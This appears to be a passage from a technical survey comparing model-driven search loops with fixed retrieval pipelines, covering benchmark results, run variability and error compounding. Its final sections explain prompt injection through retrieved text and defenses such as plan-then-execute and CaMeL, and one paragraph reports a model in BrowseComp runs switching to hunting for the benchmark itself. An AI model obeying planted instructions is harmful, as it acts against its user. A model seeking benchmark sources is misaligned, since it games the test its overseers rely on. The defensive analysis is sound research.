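BrowseComp uses the live web, so a score depends on the search engine as well as the model. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built *BrowseComp-Plus*, a version with a fixed document collection. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find web pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages and looking for missing evidence. They kept 830 of the 1,266 questions.

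The researchers also needed misleading documents, so they had GPT-4o split each question into about seven smaller queries, ran these through Google and added the results to the collection. The collection has 100,195 documents, with an average of 6.1 evidence documents per question. Researchers were still using it in November 2026, when *CORE* (2026) tested agents on all 830 questions.

In the original tests, each search returned the first 512 word pieces of five documents. The table shows some results with the best retriever, the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B. These scores are from 2025 and don't represent current models.

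| Model | Searches per question | Evidence documents found | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.9 | 7.8% | 10.4% |
| Search-R1, 32 billion parameters | 1.7 | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.7 | 36.9% | 35.4% |
| o3 | 24.0 | 73.2% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5 | 21.7 | 79.0% | 70.1% |

All these models could search repeatedly, but Qwen3-32B averaged less than one search per question, so it behaved much like a system that searches only once.

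The retriever made a large difference too. With BM25, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 55.9% and Search-R1's to 3.9%, even though both searched slightly more often. A designer can therefore improve a loop considerably by changing the retriever, without changing how the model controls the search.

Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence documents. It answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 35.4% when it had to search for the documents itself. Qwen3-32B rose from 10.4% to 83.3%. On this test, most failures came from not finding the documents, so a system that finds more of them should also answer more questions correctly.

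### Finding every relevant document

A loop may be less suited to tasks that require every relevant item. A lawyer, for example, may need every relevant case, and missing one can be serious. *MExAS* (Wolfson, 2026) tested agents on such tasks, using ten collections covering fact-checking, programming, law and medicine. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, had an F1 of 64.4%.

Such tasks resemble Blum and colleagues' missing bridge more than the Hawaii question. One relevant case may not mention the next, and finding one does not show whether any remain. The agents were also poor at recognising how incomplete their searches were. Those running in OpenAI's Codex harness rarely acknowledged that they might have missed something, even when they had reviewed less than half the collection. For a small enough collection, a fixed program that has a model check every document would at least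 avoid stopping too early.

### Whether computation explains the gains

Loops usually run the model more often and give it more text than a single search does. The extra computation might explain their better scores even if feedback contributed nothing.

In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025), Anthropic analyzed BrowseComp results and found that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought this to 95%. Anthropic concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens to solve the problem.

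That correlation comes from systems that could all react to their search results. A system that follows a longer chain has to search and read more, so its count of word pieces partly reflects how much feedback it used. The analysis cannot show how well the same number of word pieces would work without feedback.

One of Anthropic's examples does support an explanation based on computation. Asked to list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, a lead agent divided the companies among other agents and found the answers, while a single agent failed after a series of slow, sequential searches. No company's search depends on another's results, so a fixed branching workflow could divide the work in the same way. According to an extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool*, agents typically use about four times as many tokens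 as a chat, and systems of several agents use about 15 times as many as a chat.

Tests that change the model's effort have a similar problem. Chen and colleagues ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B at three levels of reasoning. From the lowest level to the highest, searches per question rose from 1.9 to 23.9 and accuracy rose from 13.4% to 34.6%, but reasoning, searching and feedback all increased together. OpenRouter, a company that provides access to many models, compared limits of 1, 5 and 25 search turns on BrowseComp in August 2026. Its best result was 89.0%, for Claude Opus 5 with 25 turns, but a higher limit also allows more reasoning, searching and feedback.

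### Comparisons at a similar budget

Ji and colleagues describe systems that limit the number of steps, the number of tokens or the time. Two systems with equal budgets on one of these measures can differ widely on another.

In Chen and colleagues' figures, GPT-5 found more of the evidence than a single search did from a roughly equal number of documents. Its 21.7 searches per question returned at most 109 documents and found 79.0% of the evidence, while a single search with the whole question found 47.7% in its top 100. With BM25, the difference was much greater. GPT-5 found 61.7% with at most 116 documents, and the single search found 4.7% in its top 100.

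Reading more documents cannot account for these gaps, but better queries might. BrowseComp questions combine several clues, and BM25 handles such questions badly. Splitting the clues into shorter queries before any search would probably find more evidence too. To isolate the effect of feedback from earlier searches, researchers could have GPT-5 write 22 queries in advance and compare them with 22 that it writes one at a time. Chen and colleagues did not test this.

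The original test of IRCoT doesn't isolate the effect of feedback either, because the loop ran the model more often than the single search did, although both had the same limit on passages.

### Loops against ideal evidence

Astaraki, Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, tested eleven models on 1,186 chemistry questions that require between one and four linked facts. In one condition, the models received exactly the passages from which the dataset's makers had written the question, which is better evidence than any real pipeline provides. In another, the models had to search for the evidence themselves in a loop.

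The loop began with a search for the user's question. The model then wrote a partial answer and chose whether to search again or finish, with a limit of five searches. At each step it saw ten new passages and up to two from each earlier search.

The models averaged 37.2% without any documents, 69.1% with the ideal passages and 80.9% with the loop. The loop's higher score is surprising because the loop could miss evidence that the ideal passages supplied. Too much text cannot explain the gap, since the ideal passages for a four-step question total only about 750 tokens.

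Reasoning explained much of the loop's advantage. GPT-4o wrote an average of ten word pieces when given the ideal passages, while the loop made it write partial answers and queries. Astaraki and colleagues therefore gave three models the ideal passages again and told them to reason step by step before answering. The numbers in brackets are the average number of word pieces written.

| Model | Ideal passages | Ideal passages with reasoning | Loop |
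|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3% (10) | 78.1% (262) | 82.0% (449) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.1% (30) | 81.5% (910) | 84.5% (715) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode | 73.3% (715) | 83.2% (2,134) | 86.1% (4,309) |

Reasoning closed between 78% and 85% of the gap, but the loop kept a lead of three or four points. Astaraki and colleagues argue that the loop keeps this lead because it matches each search to the current state of the reasoning. Their best evidence is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking mode scored three points lower with the ideal passages than in the loop, even though it wrote more with the passages.

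But the loop gave the model far more text. In a full run of five searches, the model could receive about 70 passages of up to 220 words each, counting repeats, or roughly 15,000 words. Some of those passages may have explained a compound more clearly than the ideal ones did. The loop's remaining lead could come from this additional information, from the larger amount of text or from feedback.

### Where the loop lost

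Even in this study, the loop made some answers worse. Mistral Large solved 13.8% of the questions only with the loop, but it missed about 11% that it had answered correctly when given the ideal passages, so its net gain was 2.7 points. In the loop, models also gave wrong answers to an average of 6.7% of the questions they had answered correctly from memory. The rate was 14.1% for Mistral Large and 2.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

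Among questions that a model could not answer from memory, accuracy averaged 77.9% when the searches found something on every step of the chain and 49.2% when they missed at least one. But when models answered wrongly, the retrieved passages contained the correct answer 87.3% of the time. On BrowseComp-Plus, by contrast, GPT-4.1 could answer nearly every question once it had the evidence. A loop that finds more will help less on the chemistry questions than on BrowseComp-Plus, because the models often fail to use what they find.

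The models also differed in how well they judged when to stop searching. GPT-5 answered many questions after one search, and the number was similar whether the questions needed one fact or four. Most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's early answers were to questions with one or two steps. On questions the models had failed when given ideal passages, GPT-5 was right about 64% of the time when it stopped after one search, and Sonnet about 79%.

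## Whether the next search depends on what the last one found

A reason-and-act loop lets a model change its plan after every search, as in the invented run where the model rejects Farrington. That example doesn't show how often real models do this.

The next query depends on the last result if a different result would have led to a different query. In the notation of the decision process, this means that

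π(a | M ∪ {o}) ≠ π(a | M ∪ {o′}),

where M is the memory before the result, and o and o′ are two possible results. A recorded run contains only o, so nobody can read from it what the model would have done after o′. Experiments that change the result and run the model again are better evidence, even when they are much smaller.

### New words in later queries

*Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of recorded searches. It covers 14.44 million requests that outside programs sent to DeepResearchGym, a search service for AI agents, between June and December 2025. The researchers grouped the requests into 3.97 million sessions, nearly half of which had only one query. The logs did not include the search results, so the researchers reran the queries on the same fixed copies of the web.

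For each pair of consecutive queries, they calculated

adoption rate = |N ∩ C| / |N|,

where N is the set of words in the new query that were not in the previous one, C is the set of words in all the results so far, and the bars count words. Common words such as "of" do not count. Suppose a system searches for "sixth governor of Hawaii" and then for "Linda Lingle political party". The second query has four new words. If the first results contain "Linda" and "Lingle" but not "political" or "party", the rate is 2/4, or 50%.

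The average rate was 54%, or 49% when C included only the latest results. A language model also sorted a sample of about 339,000 moves from one query to the next into four types.

| Change to the query | Share of moves | New words found in earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| Adds constraints | 21.8% | 78.4% |
| Removes constraints | 9.0% | 53.0% |
| Turns to another side of the subject | 37.1% | 69.6% |
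| Nearly repeats the last query | 32.2% | 20.9% |

The rate is set to zero when a query has no new words, which lowers the average for near-repeats. Without near-repeats, the overall average would be about 70%.

This overlap does not show that the results caused the new queries. Pages and queries about Hawaiian governors share words because they have the same subject. The model may also have known Lingle's name from training, or taken a word from the user's question, which the logs do not include. A useful comparison would be the overlap with results from a different session on the same subject.

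The rate can also miss influence. If a model reads "GOP" and then searches for "Republican", the rate does not count the new word as drawn from the evidence. Ning and colleagues state that a high rate does not establish that the evidence caused the new search terms, nor does a low rate establish that the model ignored the evidence.

Even if the results did shape the queries, the logs would not show whether a model controlled the searches, because they do not record the code that sent the requests. For example, a rule-driven loop like IRCoT would probably have a high adoption rate, because it searches with sentences that the model wrote after reading the passages.

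The same problem also affects the study's finding that only 1.35% of sessions varied the number of documents they requested. The service allows any number from 1 to 100, but most programs always asked for 1, 5 or 10. The researchers suggest that many programs have a fixed number built in. If so, the models in those programs could not change it, and the figure reflects the designers' choices.

### Repeated queries and repeated results

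The near-repeats are a more direct sign that systems often fail to adjust their searches. Of all the distinct documents returned by a near-repeat and the query before it, an average of 78% appeared in both lists, compared with 7% when the query turned to another aspect of the subject. In fact-finding sessions, near-repeats made up 43% of moves by the ninth step. The logs don't record whether the answers were right, and some repeats may have been deliberate checks or retries after a technical fault.

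Pezzuti and colleagues recorded searches by known models, two trained versions of Search-R1 and a similar trained agent called AutoRefine. These agents tended to alternate between substantially rewriting a query and repeating an earlier one exactly. Immediate repeats appeared from the third search onwards. The collection did not change, so an identical query could only return the same passages.

The pattern of rewriting was nearly the same whether or not the system reranked its results. The researchers conclude that search behaviour depends on the model and its training rather than on retrieval quality. But by their totals, the 7-billion-parameter model made about 15% fewer searches with reranking on HotpotQA, and about 22% fewer on MS MARCO, a set of web queries. The results apparently affected how many times the model searched, even if they did little to change how it reworded its queries.

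Different queries can also return much the same documents. *ITER* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a retriever for search agents, examined 26,482 trajectories from the model Tongyi-DeepResearch. Each search returned ten documents. All ten were new in the first search, but on average only 7.6 were new in the second, 6.6 in the third and 3.9 from the eighth onwards.

Some of this is unavoidable when the searches concern one subject, but the retriever also causes some of it. A standard retriever receives only the latest query, so it cannot account for which pages the model has already read. The researchers therefore gave their retriever the original question, the model's latest reasoning and its earlier queries. With Tongyi-DeepResearch, the success rate on BrowseComp-Plus was 49.2%, compared with 45.3% for a version of the retriever that received only the latest query.

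Agents that repeat their queries tend to answer less accurately. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.83 between an agent's rate of near-identical consecutive queries and its accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus. Weaker models might repeat queries more and also answer worse for other reasons, so stopping the repeats might not close the accuracy gap. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) lists duplicate queries among the faults of agents trained only on whether the final answer is right.

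The agent in Ferrazzi and colleagues' comparison searched again in only 10% of cases, and when it did, an average of 53% of the documents stayed the same. The researchers infer that a model is unlikely to reconsider once it has made a decision. That may be true, but most of their questions did not need a second search.

### Deleting one passage at a time

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues recorded a ReAct-style agent's runs on 1,000 HotpotQA questions. They then deleted each passage the agent had read, one at a time, kept everything before it the same, and had the model redo the rest of the run. After leaving out runs that ended in a single step, they had 23,322 deletions to compare with the original runs.

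They measured three changes, each positive if the passage had helped:

- Δ₁ is the F1 score of the original answer minus that of the new answer.
- Δ₂ is the nDCG@10 of the original next query minus that of the new next query.
- Δ₃ is the number of steps in the new run minus the number in the original.

The first two ranged from −1 to 1 and the third from −2 to 3. The researchers rescaled each to run from 0 to 1 and added them up:

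score = (Δ₁ + 1)/2 + (Δ₂ + 1)/2 + (Δ₃ + 2)/5.

A passage that makes no difference scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4, so a higher score means the passage helped overall. If deleting the passage about Lingle turns a right answer into a wrong one, lowers the next query's nDCG@10 from 0.6 to 0 and adds one step, the score is 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.4. The formula treats one extra step as equal to a loss of 0.4 in F1, so a passage can count as helpful without affecting the answer.

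The researchers also gave a model the question with only one passage at a time, to see whether that passage improved the answer. Of the passages, 35.7% scored above 1.4 in the deletion test but did not improve the answer on their own. The researchers call these "bridge" documents, and the Lingle passage is their main example.

That percentage is less informative than it looks. One passage rarely answers a multi-hop question, so only 3.3% of passages helped on their own, and nearly all the passages that mattered were bound to look useless when judged alone. Of all passages, 36.85% scored above 1.4. If the two measures were unrelated, we would expect 0.967 × 0.3685, or 35.6%, to be bridge documents. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues make this point themselves and treat the lack of a relationship as their main result.

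The spread of the changes is more useful for judging whether searches depend on earlier results. The standard deviation of Δ₂ was 0.44. Since no change can be larger than 1 in either direction, at least 20% of the deletions must have changed the quality of the next query to produce that spread. By the same reasoning, at least 17% changed the F1 score of the final answer. This model's next step therefore often depended on what it had just read, provided that the reruns were otherwise stable.

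On average, deleting a passage slightly improved the next query (by 0.05) and the answer (by 0.02), though it also made the runs slightly longer. Many of the deleted passages were probably distractions, since only 7.5% of them contained the answer.

### What the deletion test leaves open

The most important missing control is a rerun with nothing deleted. The researchers set the model to choose its most probable word every time and used identical hardware, but they acknowledge that this does not make a language model exactly repeatable. They do not report any such reruns, so readers cannot tell how many of the changes would have happened without the deletions.

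They argue that such noise should not affect conclusions drawn from tens of thousands of deletions. This is reasonable for averages, because random changes in opposite directions cancel out. It does not hold for the share of passages above 1.4, because noise can push a passage that made no difference past that threshold, and a larger sample does not correct this.

Deleting a passage also shortens the input and moves the passages after it. These changes could affect the model's next search even if the deleted text was irrelevant. Replacing the passage with an irrelevant one of the same length would help separate the effect of its content from the effects of length and position.

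Other choices limit how widely the result applies. The study used one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If a run had already reached the four-search limit, the test could not detect any further searching that a deletion would have caused. The study also kept only questions whose original wording retrieved every needed article in the top 50 results. This excluded questions that cannot be answered without a name from an earlier search, which would be expected to show the strongest dependence.

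The study also measured how often names from the search results appeared in the next query. Names that occurred more often in the needed passages than in the others appeared in the next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in passages that were not needed. The comparison is based on 227,139 observations.

It fits the idea that the model picks out a useful name and searches for it, but this part of the study did not delete anything. The measure, as the paper describes it, also counts names already in the question. "Hawaii" is likely to appear in the needed passages and in the next query whether or not the model has learned anything. The researchers also expected the useful names in bridge documents to carry over more often than those in passages that helped on their own. In the full sample, the rate was lower for bridge documents (5.1%) than for the other passages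 (6.2%), a result the researchers call inconclusive.

### Adding, reordering and spoiling the results

In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the documents the same and changed only their order. They tested a public research agent, Open Deep Research, on 36 questions with evidence on both sides. They ran the agent in pairs, with documents supporting a claim first in one run and documents opposing it first in the other. Both runs began with the same query and used the same random numbers to select documents. By the fourth search, the queries differed in 63.9% of the 108 pairs.

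Some of the remaining pairs would not be expected to differ, because a quarter of all pairs had the same selected documents in the same order. The experiment therefore suggests that this agent's queries depend a good deal on what it reads. The researchers warn that this can be a drawback, because an early document on one side can lead to similar queries and more documents on that side, and the agent may stop before it finds the counterevidence.

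*Programmatic Search Agents* (2026) reports a test with a control that the deletion experiment lacked. The researchers took runs in which a search had found a passage with needed evidence, but the system had left some or all of it out of the text it gave the model. They continued each run twice from that point, once with the text unchanged and once with the missing passage restored.

In the 30 cases where the passage had been completely missing, the model made an average of 10.7 more searches without it and 3.9 with it (95% confidence interval for the reduction, 2.9 to 11.7). Success rose from 63% to 80% with the passage. Over all 55 cases, including those where only part of the passage was missing, the reduction was 3.3 searches and could have been due to chance. The experiment is small, but it is good evidence that finding the information it needs can make a model stop searching.

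*DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) examines what models do when they find nothing good. It replaces the search engine with a language model that writes one document for each query and can make that document irrelevant, false or obviously untrustworthy. The study tested twelve systems on 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus, with a limit of 100 searches per question.

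The table gives results for five of the systems, averaged over the three kinds of bad document. The cost figures use Xie and colleagues' measure, which counts both text and searches.

| System | Cost, good documents | Cost, bad documents | Correct, good documents | Correct, bad documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, medium effort | 6,500 | 22,700 | 83% | 41% |
| Search-R1, 7 billion parameters | 2,800 | 5,200 | 80% | 35% |
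| AutoRefine | 1,100 | 1,100 | 67% | 28% |
| DR-Tulu | 10,600 | 29,000 | 59% | 21% |
| DR-Tulu without written reasoning | 43,900 | 53,000 | 55% | 20% |

All these systems could have searched again after a bad result. GPT-5-nano evidently did much more work, while AutoRefine did the same amount as before. AutoRefine barely used its freedom to search again, like the small Search-R1 model that almost never searched. The extra work did not fix the answers, but it could hardly have done so when every document was irrelevant or false.

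The systems also failed in different ways. When the documents were irrelevant, Search-R1's rate of wrong answers rose from 19.5% to 79.2%, while the GPT-5 models mostly declined to answer or kept searching until they reached the limit. Signs that a source was untrustworthy barely affected Search-R1, which answered 78% to 80% of questions correctly at every level of trustworthiness. Those documents were still accurate, so ignoring the signs did no harm in this test.

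A model can also overlook a helpful result. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) describes tests in which researchers planted complete solutions where models working on coding tasks would come across them. When models saw the solution to a software repair task from SWE-Bench but did not use it, they failed to acknowledge it in more than 96% of runs. Those were not search tasks, but the results show that text in a model's context window does not necessarily affect its next step.

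### The critique of ReAct

A search result can affect the next query whether or not the model writes a thought in between. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) separates the link between the evidence and the model's thought from the link between that thought and the model's query. *ReAct* attributes its gains to alternating thoughts with actions, so the link from thought to query matters for that explanation.

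Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tested that explanation in ALFWorld, the text game about household chores that ReAct's designers had also used. The original prompt contains two worked examples of the same kind of task the model has to do. The researchers changed only these examples. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed.

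| Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct examples | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Thoughts replaced with text unrelated to the task | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Both examples from a different kind of task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

Moving the thoughts to the start helped all three GPT models. Replacing them with irrelevant text helped one model and made fairly little difference to the other two. But when both examples came from a different kind of task, every model failed almost completely, even though the tasks share most of their actions. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models were largely copying similar examples. They also found that GPT-3.5 Instruct followed 40% of its thoughts with an action the game did not allow.

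The evidence about similar examples is strong, but the evidence that the thoughts matter little is mixed. Claude 3 Opus, the best of the four models with the original prompt, fell from 56.6% to 30.0% when the example thoughts were irrelevant. That is a loss of about 16 of the 60 tasks it attempted, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the content of the thoughts hardly matters. Its drop to 50.0% when the thoughts came first is only four tasks and could be chance.

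The critique also kept feedback in every version of the prompt, so the model always saw the result of each action before choosing the next. A model that opens a cabinet, finds it empty and tries another is responding to what it found, whether or not it writes a thought. In ReAct's original test on HotpotQA, adding thoughts to actions raised the score by less than two points, which suggests something similar for search.

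### Tests on trained search models

The explanation based on similar examples cannot apply in the same form to models like Search-R1, whose instructions contain no worked examples. But similar questions in training could have the same effect. Pezzuti and colleagues found that their agents went back to earlier queries less often on HotpotQA, whose questions resembled those the agents were trained on, than on the other two question sets. They suggest that the agents' learned strategies may not carry over well to unfamiliar questions.

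Researchers have since removed reasoning or planning from trained search models to see what it contributes. In *R²-Searcher* (2026), removing either the model's reasoning about its query or its reflection on the results lowered search performance by 6% to 7%. *D²Plan* (2026) compares a 3-billion-parameter model with a version that could neither make a plan nor revise one. The version without planning scored 2.6 to 7.2 points lower on each comparison. Because it lost both abilities, the gap cannot be attributed to replanning alone.

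When a model's thoughts agree with its plan, that is poor evidence that the plan is guiding the search. In *Plan Before Search* (2026), the model earned a reward during training when its later thoughts matched its plan. Without a threshold on that reward, the model began copying the plan word for word into its thoughts, and training collapsed after about 90 steps. With the threshold, the plan reward improved average scores by only about two points.

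The test closest to Verma and colleagues' question used DR-Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to write research reports. Rousseau and colleagues ran it normally and then with a program that closed each passage of reasoning as soon as the model opened it. The model could still read its results and choose its next search. With good documents, it answered 55% of questions correctly without written reasoning and 59% with it, but the runs with reasoning cost about four times as much.

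For this model, written reasoning did much more to save effort than to improve the answers. The comparison may exaggerate the saving, because DR-Tulu was trained to search with written reasoning. A model trained from the start to search without it might waste less effort.

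## What model-chosen steps do to predictability and security

A designer who fixes the steps knows a lot about every run before it starts. A system that searches once and then answers reads the same number of passages each time, from a collection the designer picked, and each run costs about the same. The question affects only which passages the system retrieves and what it answers.

The designer of a loop can guarantee only limits on what it does. The decision process that Mishra and colleagues describe has a maximum number of steps and a fixed list of actions, so a designer can cap the length of a run and leave out any tool that seems too risky. The model chooses the steps within those limits. If ReAct's instructions and question take 1,500 word pieces and each step adds 200, the total input can range from 1,500 word pieces for a one-step run to 14,700 for a seven-step run. If the tools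 include a web search, text from almost any public page can enter the context window.

### Counting the possible runs

Suppose that at each step a model can either finish or take one of m other actions, and that it has at most T steps. The number of different runs, including those that reach the limit without finishing, is

1 + m + m² + … + mᵀ.

In IRCoT, the model can only continue or stop, so m, the number of actions besides stopping, is 1. With a limit of T = 8 steps, there are nine possible sequences of steps, although the wording of the queries varies. ReAct has two actions besides finishing, search and lookup, and a limit of seven steps, which allows 255 sequences. If the model also picks from ten possible texts for each action, m is 20 and there are about 1.3 billion sequences.

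A developer can check nine sequences one by one but can only sample from a billion, and the sample may miss unexpected behaviour. In some of the BrowseComp runs that Anthropic reported in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 switched from looking for the answer to looking for the benchmark that the question came from.

In its Agent Framework documentation, Microsoft advises developers to set the order of steps in code when a process has rules, such as a document that people must draft, review, revise and approve in that order. A model can still choose its own actions within each step. *Building an internal agent*, an engineer's account of automation at the company Imprint, describes a small case in which a model with tools checked which proposed code changes the team had merged and marked them in a chat channel. It sometimes marked changes that were still waiting for review, and then nobody reviewed them.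 The engineer replaced the model's loop with an ordinary script, which lost nothing because the steps were all known beforehand.

### How much runs vary in practice

Models use only a few of the action sequences available to them. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran a ReAct-style agent ten times on each of 200 HotpotQA questions with each of four models. The ten runs followed an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences, depending on the model. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a similar range, 1.6 to 3.3, for other tool-using tasks, and many of those sequences differed only in the order of a few calls.

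Mehta's models were less accurate on questions where their runs varied more. They answered 82% to 87% of questions correctly when the ten runs followed at most two sequences, compared with 41% to 65% when the runs followed four or more. Hard questions probably cause both the variation and the errors, but the link remained statistically significant for three of the four models after Mehta controlled for difficulty. A majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by no more than two points, apparently because the runs tended to repeat the same mistakes. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy to 87% or 88% for three of the models, but left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered.

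Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, studied a system in commercial use that answers questions about software products. They ran each of 739 questions ten times and checked whether the system retrieved the page with the answer.

| Measure | Questions or runs with the right page |
|---|---|
| Found in at least one of ten runs | 69.4% |
| Average over all runs | 61.5% |
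| Found in all ten runs | 50.9% |
| A simpler system that searches once | 61.8% |

On average, the loop found the page no more often than a single search, which found it for 61.8% of the questions. But a single search with the same words in an unchanging collection should return the same results each time, so it would succeed on the same questions in every run. For 18.5% of the questions, the loop found the page in some runs but not in others.

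The loop wrote more complete answers than the simpler system but did not search better. A language model judge rated the loop's answers 97.0% for completeness, against 74.4% for the simpler system's. However, the retrieved documents supported only 82.9% of the loop's claims, compared with 95.7% of the simpler system's.

About a quarter of the pairs of runs gave answers that differed in meaning. For each of these pairs, Gupta and colleagues found the first step at which the two runs differed. In 43.9% of the pairs, that step was part of the search, and nearly half of those differences were in the number of queries the model sent at the start. A designer could set that number in advance, though the researchers did not test whether this would help. In another 18.0%, the steps matched and only the final writing differed, so a fixed pipeline would not remove all the variation.

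Open-ended research varies much more. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, sent the same cybersecurity prompt to Google's research agent ten times. They measured the overlap between two reports as

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of items that both contain divided by the number that either contains. The median overlap was 0.12 for the names of people, products, organisations and the like. For web addresses it was just over 0.01. A typical report cited 79 addresses, so two reports shared only about two. Different pages can support the same claim, and this was one system with one prompt, but a reader who wanted to check a report by running the agent again would get an almost entirely new set of sources.

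Some of this variation comes from the search engine rather than the model. According to *DR Tulu* (2025), the paper on the research model of that name, the same query sent to Google twice at nearly the same time returned noticeably different results. A fixed pipeline that searches the live web therefore takes a predictable number of steps but may retrieve different evidence each time it runs.

### Errors that add up

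A longer run has more chances to go wrong. If each of N steps is right with probability p, independently of the others, all of them are right with probability pᴺ. At 95% per step, ten steps all succeed about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Small improvements in p allow much longer runs, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out. A run can have 13 steps at 95% per step, or 68 at 99%, before its chance of success falls below half.

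Now suppose the system notices and repairs a wrong step with probability r. A step then ends well with probability

p + (1 − p) × r.

| Chance of repair | Ten steps at 95% each |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 78% |
| 0.8 | 90% |

If a loop and a fixed sequence have the same number of steps, the loop is more reliable if it repairs any of its mistakes. But loops usually take more steps. A fixed sequence of four steps that each succeed 95% of the time succeeds 81% of the time overall. A loop that takes ten equally reliable steps to do the same job must repair at least 59% of its mistakes to match that. This comparison assumes that the four fixed steps are the right ones.

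Checking can also do damage, because a model may abandon a step that was right. If it does so with probability d, the step ends well with probability

p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × r,

and checking helps only if (1 − p) × r is larger than p × d. At 95% accuracy there are 19 right steps for every wrong one, so r must be more than 19 times d. A model that abandons just 2% of its right steps has to repair 38% of its wrong ones to break even. The loss is not hypothetical, since the models in Astaraki and colleagues' chemistry tests gave wrong answers in the loop to some questions they had answered correctly from memory.

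A system can make this kind of repair even when the model does not control its steps. Iter-RetGen corrected Jesse Hogan's height in its second round, which a rule had scheduled.

### How often agents repair their mistakes

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 runs of agents doing programming, computer use and scientific data analysis. After a first mistake, the agents still completed the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. If search agents recovered at the same rate, the ten-step run would succeed about 72% of the time instead of 60%.

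That estimate is rough, because search agents may recover more or less often. The programming agents often missed their errors but recovered anyway, because failed tests and error messages exposed them. The computer-use agents noticed more of their errors but got less help from their environment and stayed stuck. Search is probably closer to computer use, since a page about the wrong governor triggers no error message.

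Mistakes also come in clusters. In the same runs, a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong, so errors were not independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats independence as a useful baseline rather than an established law. It says real runs tend either to go well or to fail completely.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) models runs in which the system can repair errors. A run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently and a chance r of being repaired. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps without repair, compared with about 60% when r = 0.25. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that a long run can tolerate frequent errors if the system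 removes them before they spread.

Wang and colleagues also looked at 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of them on questions that called for web searches or other tools. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run ended, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model did the labelling. The sample leaves out runs that recovered because of such evidence, so these figures do not show how often agents repair their errors.

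### Instructions planted in retrieved text

The errors described so far are accidental, but a prompt injection is a deliberate attack. The attacker places instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, to make the system do something its user did not ask for. This can work because the user's request and the retrieved text are in the same context window, and the model cannot reliably tell which to obey.

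What planted text can change depends on how much the model controls.

| Design | The answer | The words of later queries | Which steps run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | Yes | There are none | No |
| IRCoT | Yes | Yes | Only when the loop stops |
| Program written before any search | Yes | Yes, if the program builds queries from results | Only which prepared branch runs |
| Reason-and-act loop | Yes | Yes | Yes, within its tools and step limit |

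If a loop can only search a public collection, the worst result is usually a false answer or a wasted search. The risk grows when the same model can also read private files, send messages or spend money. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) objects to ReAct for web tasks because of this risk, since the model picks each action while reading text from strangers. An attacker would exploit the same freedom that lets the model drop Farrington and try another page.

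### Fixing the plan before reading

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) assumes that current models will sometimes obey instructions planted in the text they read. It therefore proposes designing systems so that untrusted text cannot trigger a harmful action once a model has read it.

One security pattern is plan-then-execute, which ReWOO also uses to reduce the amount of text the model processes. If a user asks the model to send today's schedule to their boss, the model plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss, before the code opens the calendar. Instructions hidden in a calendar entry could change the text of the email but could not change the recipient or add a third call.

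A stricter version has the model write a whole program. CaMeL, a system from 2025, works this way with two models, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain. The planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but never the retrieved text. A second model reads that text and has no tools. For the Hawaii question, the planning model might write

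```
page1 = search("sixth governor of Hawaii")
name  = reader("Who was the state's sixth governor?", page1)
page2 = search(name)
party = reader("Which party did this person join?", page2)
return party
```

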